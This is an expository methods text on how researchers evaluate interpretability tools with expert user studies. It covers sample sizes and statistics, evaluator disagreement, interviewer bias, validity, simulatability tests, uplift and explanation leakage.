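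The failures are also harder to see. Nielsen and Landauer point out that a test reveals a problem only if the user experiences it and the researcher then recognises it. Researchers who watch the same session often disagree about what the problems were. An expert who is lost in a menu will hesitate or complain, but one who confidently draws a false conclusion looks just like a satisfied user unless the researchers know the right answer. Without ground truth, λ for this kind of failure is close to zero, and if λ is zero, the formula predicts that no failures will be found with any number of users.

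### What a few correct answers can show

Suppose that the researchers do have ground truth, and that all three experts in a study reach the right conclusion. The observed success rate is 100%, but with only three participants that estimate is very uncertain. The usual textbook formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero, because it relies on an approximation that fails for very small samples. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes an exact method for such cases.

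For unanimous success the method is simple. If the true success rate among all such experts is p, the chance that n of them all succeed is p^n. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p at which this chance is 2.5%, so p = 0.025^(1/n). (The other 2.5% is reserved for the upper end.)

| Result | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 correct | 29% |
| 5 of 5 correct | 48% |
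| 12 of 12 correct | 74% |
| 35 of 35 correct | 90% |

Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with a tool that fails most of its users. Five out of five do not quite rule out a success rate of one half, the rate expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. With four out of five, the lower end of the interval falls to 28%. These intervals also assume that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the tool, but researchers often recruit colleagues or people already interested in the method.

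A high success rate doesn't show that the tool was responsible, since good experts may reach the right answer with whatever they normally use. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, which requires more participants. For example, six experts might work with the tool and six similar experts without it. If five in the first group find the flaw in the model and one in the second does, the tool looks very successful.

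Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the tool made no difference. Six of the twelve experts found the flaw. Suppose those six would have found it with or without the tool. Random assignment could have split the twelve experts into two groups of six in 924 equally likely ways. In 36 of these, five of the six who found the flaw are in the tool group, and in one all six are, so 37 splits are at least as favourable to the tool as the real one. Another 37 are at least as lopsided in the other direction, and 74 out of 924 gives p = 0.08. By the usual convention, which requires a p below 0.05, the study has not shown that the tool helps.

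The study has not shown that the tool is useless, either. If the one expert who failed with the tool had succeeded, p would have been 0.015, so whether the result is significant depends on one person. Even if the true success rates were five in six with the tool and one in six without it, a very large benefit, a study with six people in each group would reach p < 0.05 only 38% of the time. With twelve in each group, the same observed proportions of success would give a p of about 0.003.

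Fox's rule of thumb also distinguishes finding problems from measuring performance. She suggests 5 to 10 participants per user group for a test that looks for problems and 20 to 30 per group for one that makes statistical comparisons.

### Models are a second sample

A study with many participants may still test a tool on only one model. The tool may work well there because the model's flaw is unusually easy to see, or because the developers were working with that model when they designed the tool. Kim and colleagues' participants all sorted features from the same autoencoder, and Sondag and colleagues' experts both examined the same forest of decision trees. Adding participants to either study would not have shown whether the tool works on other models.

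An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a tool raises users' accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. The benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, and between models by the same amount. If P people each inspect M models, the standard error of the estimated average benefit is roughly

√(20²/P + 20²/M)

leaving aside the noise in individual sessions. With twenty people and one model it is 20.5 points, twice as large as the benefit itself. With two hundred people and one model it is still 20 points. With five people who each inspect four models it is 13.4 points, although this design takes the same number of sessions as twenty people and one model.

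Psychologists have long faced this problem with their stimuli, such as the words and pictures they show participants. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that researchers who want to generalise beyond their particular stimuli must analyse them as a sample, as they do participants. If they don't, adding participants increases the rate of false positives, which can approach 100%. With enough people, a peculiarity of the chosen stimuli becomes statistically significant, and the researchers mistake it for a general effect. To avoid this, they can use a statistical model with random effects (terms for chance variation) for both people and stimuli. In a study of an interpretability tool, the stimuli include the models being studied and the individual predictions that participants try to explain.

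It is hard to say how many models are enough, but a handful is clearly a small sample. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats results from fewer than five independent models as essentially descriptive and advises researchers not to generalise beyond the models they tested. Five slightly different fine-tunes of one base model probably don't count as five independent models, because they share most of what they learned. The same paper recommends using the same questions in every condition and comparing scores question by question, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

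None of this matters if the question concerns only one model. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool helps its doctors check the diagnostic model it already uses should test that model, and can reasonably spend its whole budget on participants. Most papers about interpretability tools, however, make broader claims.

### How researchers justify their numbers

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with user studies, published between 2012 and mid-2022, and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. Their standard was lenient. They accepted a power analysis, which calculates how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, but also consistency with earlier studies, or practical limits such as money and the availability of participants. A sentence explaining that few qualified experts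 could take part would have been enough. None of the 27 qualitative studies justified their sample size.

They also found that 68.2% of the papers generalised broadly, for instance concluding that "people prefer" one kind of explanation when the study had shown this only for its participants. This figure probably overstates the problem, because one broad sentence in the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion was enough for a paper to count, even if its other claims were careful, and the present tense could make a claim look broad. Still, 127 of the 150 papers that generalised gave no reason for their sample size.

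Among the quantitative studies, Peters and Carman found no significant evidence that those with broader claims had larger samples (p = 0.061). When they excluded papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed, the difference was significant (p = 0.027), so this part of their case is weak. Their finding about the lack of justification is stronger, since the figure was still 83% among the peer-reviewed papers.

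Peters and Carman excluded studies with five or fewer participants because they considered such samples too small to be valid. The evaluations of DECODE, XALIGN and RAGExplorer, which had three or four experts each, would not have qualified. The review therefore does not show how the smallest studies compare with larger ones.

Sample sizes vary widely in other reviews. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants and an average of 95. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found an average of 34.5 participants. About half of its quantitative studies (21) had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.

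### When a small sample is enough

One participant can be enough to show that something is possible, or to refute a claim that something never happens. If developers say that no trained user will misread their display, one trained user who misreads it proves them wrong. Likewise, the NeuroBreak expert who switched off neurons was enough to cast doubt on the tool's labels.

Small samples can also detect very large effects. If everyone succeeds with a tool and everyone fails without it, four people in each group are enough to give p = 0.03 on Fisher's test. With three people in each group, even this result gives p = 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

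Detecting small effects requires far more people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared explanations with different levels of correctness. It had about 50 people at each level, which gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points in participants' accuracy. However, Peters and Carman note that with a very large sample, a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant.

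A study needs fewer people if it measures each one repeatedly. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people interpret AI explanations, showed each participant only one of six conditions. Its sample-size calculation called for 318 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) put every participant through all six of its conditions. Its calculation called for only 30 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the same size.

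Testing each person in every condition reduces the number of people needed, because each person provides more data and because comparing people with themselves removes the differences in general ability between them. In the simplest case, with two conditions and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two scores, a study needs about a quarter as many people as it would with separate groups. For interpretability tools this suggests a crossover design, in which each expert works both with the tool and without it, though the experts may improve with practice or remember what they saw. Asking each expert many questions also makes that expert's score more precise, but it doesn't make a group of three experts more representative.

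Qualitative studies have a different standard for sample size. Peters and Carman point out that with fewer participants, researchers can get closer to them and understand their experience in more depth. Such a study can stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews produce no new ideas or opinions. Saturation resembles the flattening of Nielsen and Landauer's curve, and researchers can document it similarly, by reporting how many new themes each interview added. They have a reasonable argument for stopping at five experts if the fourth and fifth raised nothing new, but if the fifth raised as many new points as the first, they should say so and preferably continue.

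Saturation is a good reason to stop collecting complaints and suggestions, because it concerns what participants think. It does not show that they are right about the model. Experts with similar training may all misread a display in the same way, and their interviews would then soon stop producing anything new.

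## Who the experts are and how the session shapes their answers

Papers usually call their participants "experts" and give their job titles or years of experience. Readers also need to know what the participants are expert in, because different kinds of expertise qualify people to judge different parts of an interpretability tool.

### Four kinds of expertise

Domain experts, such as doctors or meteorologists, know the subject that the model makes predictions about. They are often the tool's intended users, and they can tell whether a pattern makes sense in the world, but not whether the model uses it. If a diagnostic model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful explanation will look wrong to a radiologist, who may blame the tool rather than the model. Domain experts may also have trouble with the display, as the weather specialist in the XALIGN study did.

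Machine-learning experts know how training goes wrong and can often check a claim with their own code. But they may rate a tool lower because it doesn't fit their established methods. Interpretability researchers know how explanation methods fail, so they are the best people to ask whether an explanation might be unfaithful. They are also scarce, probably know the tool's developers, and can use displays that the intended users could not. Specialists in interface design notice misleading colour scales and hidden controls, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge whether the displayed numbers describe the model accurately.

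Mackay, in *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, raises the same difficulty about reviewers of papers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. She asks whether someone with long experience of graphical interfaces but no background in statistics is an expert on an experiment that compares interfaces. She distinguishes expertise in the discipline, in the specific content and in the techniques used. Researchers can do much the same for participants by stating which kinds of expertise each person has and relying on each person's comments only where they apply. A panel with mixed expertise covers more topics, but its members' comments can't be counted as separate judgments on the same question.

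### Novices and experts with the same tool

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied how proficiency changes the way data scientists use SHAP. They gave 12 experts and 11 novices a notebook with *Titanic* passenger data, a model that predicted who survived, a SHAP tutorial and a set of SHAP charts. Participants thought aloud while they explored, and could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions and took part in an interview.

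Novices scored 80.9% on the questions and experts 74.2%. The gap is less than one question out of ten, and scores varied so much within each group (standard deviations of 16 to 17 points) that it could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to working style more than ability, but these scores are not enough to confirm that. Their observations of how people worked are more informative. Novices inspected the charts closely and checked them again before answering. Experts tended to read the tutorial, study one chart, skim the similar ones, and then rely on intuition or their own analysis. Both groups were about equally confident, at roughly 6 out of 7.

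The two groups also made different mistakes. Novices treated SHAP's output as ground truth. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, the reverse of what happened on the *Titanic*, and thought an individual prediction was consistent with this. Experts were more sceptical, but sometimes for a bad reason. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model. Only two experts correctly distinguished SHAP's behaviour from problems in the data or the model, and saw that the charts could help reveal those problems.

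Experts also preferred dense charts that let them draw their own conclusions, while novices preferred simple bar charts. Three experts may therefore ask a developer to add detail that will confuse less experienced users, and three novices might approve of the same tool too readily. Researchers should recruit people at the level of the intended users and, if the tool is for both groups, report their results separately.

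Test scores and self-ratings can be unreliable ways to identify experts. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on a validated test of AI literacy. In interviews, most of these people turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round. They also dropped a self-rating scale because almost everyone rated themselves highly. For the second round, they recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts. Before the task, they asked people to describe their recent work and moved anyone whose knowledge clearly didn't match their score to a different group.

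That short interview is a good check for any study, though recruiting through contacts makes participants more likely to know the researchers. Even after this screening, "expert" meant a score of at least 67% on the literacy test, and every participant was aged between 21 and 30. Data scientists with twenty years' experience might behave differently.

### Evaluators who see different problems in the same session

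The findings of a usability study depend partly on who analyzes the sessions. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators separately analyze the same four videotaped usability sessions. They found 93 problems in total, of which 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% were each found by only one. Since all four watched the same tapes, differences between the users cannot explain the disagreement. Each evaluator then chose the ten most severe problems from the full list, and no problem appeared on all four lists.

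Evaluators agreed more about severe problems. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), a second report on the same study, says that 41% of severe problems were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. Across eleven studies of three methods (think-aloud tests and two kinds of inspection), the average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Experienced evaluators disagreed too, and no method was consistently better than the others.

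These percentages depend on how a researcher decides whether two evaluators have found the same problem. For example, one evaluator might write "the user ignored the legend" and another might write "the user thought blue meant a positive effect". If two evaluators list five problems each and a strict researcher matches only one pair, there are nine different problems and the evaluators agree on 11% of them. A more lenient researcher who matches three pairs will count seven problems and report 43% agreement from the same lists.

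Hornbæk and Frøkjær had fifty novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the problems they had found, first individually and then in teams. Ten HCI experts independently matched the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and the evaluator effect was about the same size whoever did the matching. But individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were alike. Hornbæk and Frøkjær therefore reject the assumption that a correct matching exists, and treat matching as a way of making sense of the problems.

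Their objection is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, including the 20% and 46% above. But a substantial evaluator effect remained under every matching, so the objection does not make a single evaluator's list more reliable. Working in teams seemed to improve agreement, and the evaluators were happier with the results, although people in a group may also agree because they defer to one another.

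When three experts review a tool by inspecting it, another three would probably list noticeably different problems. Developers therefore can't assume that a display is clear just because none of the first three complained about it.

In a think-aloud study, the evaluator is the researcher who analyses the recordings, often one of the tool's developers. Judging by the figures from the four evaluators, each working alone would on average have reported only about half of the 93 problems. Adding a second evaluator is an easy remedy even where experts are scarce, because that person can watch the same recordings and the study needs no more participants. At least two people, one from outside the development team, should list the problems separately. They can then merge their lists and report how they matched the problems and how many each person found.

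The *PatchLens* study is a good example of reporting disagreement openly. Two researchers independently sorted 183 written comments into categories. Their agreement was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose only to 0.58 with broader categories, and both figures are below the usual standards. The researchers discussed every difference until they agreed, published the low scores, and drew no statistical conclusions from the counts.

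### Pressures during the session

Some participants already have a stake in the tool they evaluate. Two of RAGExplorer's four experts, for example, were collaborators. When collaborators approve of a tool, it is partly because the developers listened to them. Their feedback is useful while the tool is still changing, but to evaluate the finished tool, researchers should recruit outsiders or at least report the two groups separately. They should not count co-authors as participants at all.

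The person running the session can also influence the answers. Psychologists use the term demand characteristics for cues that let participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan et al., 2012) measured the effect of one such cue in 450 short interviews in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 people the same video clip on two identical phones and said that one phone used her new video player. The clip on that phone was preferred 2.5 times as often as the other (103 people to 41), and 56 people thought the two looked the same.

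The ratio was highest, at 5 to 1, when a foreign interviewer with a translator spoke to auto-rickshaw drivers. Among students at an elite scientific institute, it was 2.3 to 1 with the foreign interviewer and 1.7 to 1 with a local one, though the second result was not statistically significant on its own.

In the second experiment, the researchers made one clip obviously worse by reducing its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer had no connection to either clip, one student in 50 preferred the bad one. When the foreign interviewer said that the bad clip used her player, ten in 50 did. Among the drivers, the number who preferred the bad clip rose from four in 50 to 18 with the local interviewer and to 27 with the foreign interviewer and translator.

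The students are the closest match to an expert panel, since they knew the technology and, as graduate students like the interviewers, had similar social status. Most of them (38 of 50) still chose the better clip when the host favoured the worse one, which suggests that a host mainly sways peers when the choice is close. Many of the questions researchers ask about an interpretability tool are close in this way, because participants have no independent way of knowing whether an explanation is right.

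Participants often gave detailed reasons for their choices. One student, who had watched two identical clips, said that the interviewer's had "a better frame rate". Dell and colleagues take such comments as a sign that people sincerely believed what they said. Politeness could also produce them. Either way, a detailed and convincing reason was no evidence that the clip was better. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the design they are testing and to ask for facts rather than opinions. For an interpretability tool, this means using a host who did not build it and does not say who did. If the field is so small that participants will recognise the tool anyway, they can at least criticise it anonymously.

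In the workshop that preceded *PatchLens*, thirteen philosophy graduate students tried logit lens, which converts a language model's intermediate activations into the words they are closest to. When the researchers asked for their views of interpretability techniques, several either had none or said that their trust in logit lens came from their interaction with the facilitators rather than from its output. Specialists would probably rely less on the facilitators than these novices did. But if the researchers hadn't asked, they might have taken the students' trust as a judgement of the method. A study could test for this by including some output from a deliberately scrambled version of the tool, without telling participants which output it is. If they trust the scrambled output just as much, their confidence does not depend on what the tool shows them.

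Hiding the developer's identity does not help if participants can tell which tool is new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features such as colour and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the one labelled "new". Participants rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher and missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse. So a label can affect performance as well as opinion, though the effect on performance was smaller and less consistent. Researchers comparing two tools should call them A and B, vary the order and give both the same visual polish.

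The choice of examples also shapes participants' answers. The *PatchLens* developers checked that every prompt in the guided activities gave an interpretable result. That is sensible in a tutorial, but an evaluation that uses only such examples leaves out cases where the tool might fail. In an earlier pilot, two people lost confidence in PatchLens after prompts that ended with a space produced misleading output, which led the developers to fix a bug. Researchers should use one set of examples for training and another for the evaluation. The second set can include cases that participants bring, cases drawn at random from ordinary use, and a few on which the tool is known to do badly.

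Rating scales can also lead participants. Many consist of favourable statements, such as "I understand why the model made this prediction", and some people tend to agree with positive statements whatever they think. A question can lead participants towards unfavourable answers too. Naqvi and colleagues report asking about instances in which participants had blindly trusted a SHAP chart. If they used those words, they presupposed that such instances existed. Researchers can balance favourable statements with unfavourable ones and add a "cannot tell" option. Better still, they can begin with a question of fact, such as which feature mattered most in a particular case and where on the screen the participant saw this.

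A long list of ratings can also contain less information than it seems to. In the main *PatchLens* study, 15 of the 61 participants gave the same rating to all nine statements about what they understood. In the pilot, nine people completed a usability questionnaire, and the developers treated the low average score, 51.9 out of 100, as a sign that there were problems to find rather than as a measurement of the tool's usability.

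### Five questions about validity

Gray and Salzman (1998), in *Damaged Merchandise?*, give a more systematic way to look for faults. They examined five influential experiments that compared methods of finding usability problems, and concluded that small design flaws made much of the resulting advice unreliable. They group the flaws under five kinds of validity, four of which come from a textbook by Cook and Campbell. For each kind, the table lists a question to ask about an expert study.

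| Kind of validity | Question | Typical fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Is the difference bigger than the differences between people? | One unusually good participant in a group of three | Test more people, or test each person with and without the tool, and show individual results |
| Internal | Did the tool cause the difference? | The group with the tool also had more experience or more help | Assign people at random, keep the setting the same, and hide the group from whoever marks the answers |
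| Construct | Did people use the tool as intended, and did the researchers measure what they say they measured? | Ratings of understanding stand in for understanding | Record how people used the tool, and ask questions with known answers |
| External | To whom, and to what, does the result apply? | Every participant comes from the laboratory that built the tool | Recruit elsewhere, or limit the claim to people like the participants |
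| Conclusion | Do the claims follow from what the researchers did? | The paper recommends the tool for a purpose that nobody tested | Label advice based on experience as advice |

Gray and Salzman call an unusually good or bad participant a "Wildcard". Someone who scores 40 points above the others raises the average of a group of three by 13 points, and that of a group of twenty by two. One of the five experiments had three people in each inspection group. The stated justification was the advice that three evaluators are enough to inspect an interface, but Gray and Salzman object that this advice is for finding problems, not for comparing groups. They counted 57 claims in that paper that relied on a difference between two numbers being real. One was that a group had found "almost twice as many" serious problems as another, based on totals of five and three.

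Gray and Salzman consider construct validity the most important issue. To explain it, they borrow the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven's example of an axe, which one can judge by its steel and handle or by how well it cuts. Specialists who inspect an interface are judging its features rather than how well people perform with it, and some of the problems they report will be false alarms. Gray and Salzman describe an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which one version of a program fixed all 29 problems that an inspection had identified. People were no faster with it than with a version that fixed just two problems, which the researchers had found by watching users. Only five people tested each version and the researchers measured only time, so the other repairs may have had benefits that the experiment missed. Still, an expert's complaint about a display is a prediction that users will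 have trouble, and researchers can test it.

Researchers can make experts' predictions more reliable by asking them to explain their reasoning. In *Reconditioned Merchandise*, Cockton, Woolrych and Hindmarch gave reviewers a form that required them to record how they found each suspected problem, give evidence for it, and justify dropping any problem. User testing confirmed 50% of the reviewers' predictions, and between 48% and 63% in a repeat, compared with 31% in an earlier study with a simpler form. These were separate studies, so the form may not account for the whole improvement. The idea transfers easily to interpretability. An expert who says that a model relies on barium content to classify glass can point to the part of the display that suggests this, and say what result would change their mind.

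### Combining methods whose faults differ

Mackay welcomed Gray and Salzman's critique but replied that no single study can deal with every threat to validity. A laboratory experiment gives precise measurements in an artificial setting, while a study of people at work is realistic but hard to control, and improving either precision or realism usually reduces the other. She recommends triangulation, which means investigating the same question with different methods. She also wants reviewers to value papers with modest claims, since exciting results may come from careless analysis.

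Her own example is a study of automated tips for learning a text editor. Participants worked in pairs, and both received the same tip at the same time. The tip was relevant to what one was doing and effectively random for the other. They learned the commands equally well from relevant and random tips, but all except one enjoyed the relevant tips and disliked the random ones. Test scores alone would have favoured the cheaper random tips, and interviews alone would have suggested that relevance helped people learn. With both results, the developers knew they had to choose between lower cost and users' enjoyment.

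*Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, a later paper in this debate, compares evaluation methods to recipes and argues that researchers should pay more attention to "what gets cooked, and how it gets cooked". On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether expert studies in general are good evidence. Two studies can both consist of a demonstration, a think-aloud session and an interview, yet differ greatly in value because of who took part, who hosted and which examples they used.

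An interview and a questionnaire from the same host in the same hour share most of their biases, so their agreement means little. It means more if people who praise a tool in an interview also answer questions about the model correctly, provided that someone else wrote the questions and established the answers without using the tool.

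## Scoring understanding against a comparison condition

To test whether a tool taught people anything true about a model, researchers need questions with known answers and a comparison condition. Their choice of both can determine whether the tool appears to work.

### High ratings and low scores

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools. Some used SHAP. The others used charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a set of curves shows the whole model. The model used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had altered the data to create the kinds of problems that data scientists had described to them in interviews. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners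 to 38, the average, which is a common and careless way to fill in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at 38.

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the session's six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that three differently worded categories all meant federal employees. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the jump at age 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

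Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and charts. They asked what the axes represented. Depending on the chart, between 2% and 6% gave an accurate account of the axis that shows a feature's score. The marking was strict, since an answer that repeated the axis title counted only as superficial. But about half of the answers were simply wrong, often because people took the scores for the model's predictions. About two-thirds of participants still rated the model above the midpoint for readiness to deploy. (More experienced people gave lower ratings.)

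People have an illusion of understanding when they think they understand something better than they do. Self-ratings still carry some information. In the survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts also did better on four multiple-choice questions about them (a correlation of 0.49). But those questions were about what a chart showed, such as which feature ranked third, and people can answer them without knowing what the scores mean.

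A more direct test is whether people who feel that an explanation has shown them the model's reasons can predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had students rate from 1 to 7 how well explanations showed why the model had reached its answer, then predict its output for a slightly altered input. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for census data was almost the same. Both ranges are consistent with either a modest link between ratings and accuracy or no link.

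People can even prefer the explanation that is worse at exposing an AI's errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether meals exceeded a certain fat content, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Each person saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Most people (63%) preferred the lists, and they felt that they understood the AI equally well with either. But when the AI was wrong, they answered 63% of questions correctly with the photographs and 48% with the lists. Their accuracy did not differ significantly when the AI was right.

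The same researchers asked another 183 people to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the meal themselves. This time 62% preferred the photographs, and accuracy was 64% with either explanation. The prediction task therefore reversed the preference and did not show the difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had to study the explanations to predict the AI's answer, but could ignore them when judging a meal.

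The team also ran 11 think-aloud sessions in which people judged the meals themselves. Eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction task, possibly because talking made them think harder about the explanations. The sample was small and mostly graduate students, so the difference may come from who took part. Still, researchers who want to score decisions should probably let participants make them in silence and ask for their reasoning afterwards.

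Later results agree with these experiments, which are several years old. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a document-matching experiment that stood in for matching papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, yet they made significantly worse decisions. Highlights designed for the task did improve decisions. In the 2026 study by Naqvi and colleagues, people who used SHAP were still highly confident and still misread it.

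### Four things to score

Researchers can score four main kinds of performance. The first is forward simulation, or predicting the model's output. Its main weakness is that people can do well by solving the problem themselves. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who always gives the correct answer will score 90% without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. With two possible answers, a person who always gives the correct one then scores 50%.

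Prior knowledge can also draw participants' attention away from the explanations. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested 46 people on a model that sorted homes by price. In a trial run, participants relied on their own ideas of how crime rates should affect prices and paid less attention to what LIME or SHAP displayed, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This made the test a purer measure of how well people read the explanations, but less realistic, since real users know what the features mean. Everyone in the study saw either LIME or SHAP explanations, so the scores can show which of the two helped more but not whether either was better than no explanation.

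In the second kind, counterfactual simulation, people predict how the model will respond to a changed input. One of Hase and Bansal's examples is the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model classed as positive. They changed it to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two" and asked whether the classification would change. LIME's explanation gave most weight to "funny" and "moment", which were still there, so a careful reader would expect no change, and the review was still classed as positive. People gave three correct answers out of six before seeing explanations from LIME or one other method, and five out of six afterward. Such questions test whether people know what the model's output depends on. However, automatic editing often produces sentences nobody would write, and people may find it hard to guess how a model handles them.

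The third kind is finding an error, as in the study by Kaur and colleagues. This is often why people use an interpretability tool, but participants who suspect everything will score well if only the errors they find are counted. Researchers should therefore include some features or predictions with nothing wrong and count false alarms. They also need to know what errors exist, which they can ensure by deliberately training a flaw into the model.

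The fourth kind is making a better decision with the model's help, which people can do without understanding the model. Buçinca and colleagues found that explanations improved decisions about meals even though the researchers had written the recommendations and explanations themselves, with no model involved.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do with a tool than without it:

uplift = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without the tool

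A tool's measured uplift depends on what "without the tool" means. In the experiment on meals, people who had no AI were right 46% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendations and 74% for those who also saw explanations. The recommendations and explanations together raised accuracy by 28 points, and the explanations accounted for 6 of them. Someone who compared only the first and last groups could credit the explanations with a benefit that came mostly from the recommendations.

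Even the 6 points are less certain than they look. The groups without explanations had only 18 and 19 people. The reported p-value of 0.02 assumes that about 2,000 answers were independent, but they came from 84 people, and answers from the same person tend to be alike. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results. The AI was right in about 75% of cases, so people with explanations did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation.

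Uplift can also be measured by testing the same people before and after they see explanations. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples again with explanations and repeated the same predictions. However, seeing the examples a second time might improve predictions on its own. A group that restudied the examples without explanations would show how large that effect is.

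Across 39 tests with 32 students, only one combination of method and data showed a clear benefit. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. On film reviews, its estimated gain was 1 point, plus or minus nearly 10. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, a method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. Each grouping involved ten comparisons, and neither result (p = 0.014 and p = 0.032) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Both results are worth testing again, but they are weak grounds for recommending either method.

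### Explanations that give away the answer

Leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the model output that participants are asked to predict. Suppose they must predict whether a model will class a review as positive, and the explanation reads "The critic praises the acting, so this review is positive." They can score highly by copying the last word, even if they have no idea what the model would do with the next review. Leakage is often less obvious than this. For example, a LIME display can include the model's predicted probability, which also reveals the output.

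Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs that had been explained to them. To avoid this in their own forward test, they explained one set of inputs and asked participants about another. In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input. They cannot score well by repeating the original output, because the researchers chose the changes so that the output stayed the same half of the time.

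Sometimes researchers want to score the explanation of a particular output and cannot separate the two sets. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a correction for these cases, using a language model as the user. An explanation counts as leaking if this simulator can work out the output from the explanation alone. The method averages the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then takes the unweighted average of the two.

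In an invented example, 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 60% to 100%. The other 10 do not leak, and accuracy stays at 60%. The ordinary uplift is 36 points. The adjusted uplift is 20 points, the average of the two groups' uplifts (40 and 0). Even the adjusted figure is too high, because all of the benefit came from leaks, so researchers should also report the two groups separately.

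A good explanation can leak, because it is hard to justify a verdict without hinting at it. By the paper's estimate, explanations written by humans leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. At 97%, only 3% of explanations are in the non-leaking group, and half of the adjusted score depends on them.

A more recent study suggests that these precautions are not enough when language models replace human participants, as they increasingly do because they are cheaper. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a classification task and the class names, but no information about the target model. On several datasets, the language models still predicted the target model's outputs correctly more than 70% of the time. Because the researchers had balanced the cases so that always giving the true answer would score 50%,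 the language models must have made many of the same mistakes as the target model.

Adding explanations barely changed the simulators' predictions. For the class "dentist", one method's description was about teeth and dentistry, and another's was about professors and scholarship. Both methods had the same average score on a set of three medical professions.

Some researchers already replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the simulator cannot solve the task directly. Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with an explanation that revealed which class each label stood for but contained nothing about how the model works. It beat every real method. They recommend including such an explanation in every test with hidden labels, and using more cases that the target model gets wrong.

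Both recommendations are useful for studies with people. Experts may pay more attention to explanations than these simulators did, but they too can share a model's mistakes, for instance when both misread a sarcastic review. The baseline should therefore be the score that participants achieve without explanations. In Hase and Bansal's study, this was 63% for reviews and 71% for census data, well above the 50% expected from random guessing.

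### Comparison with no tool

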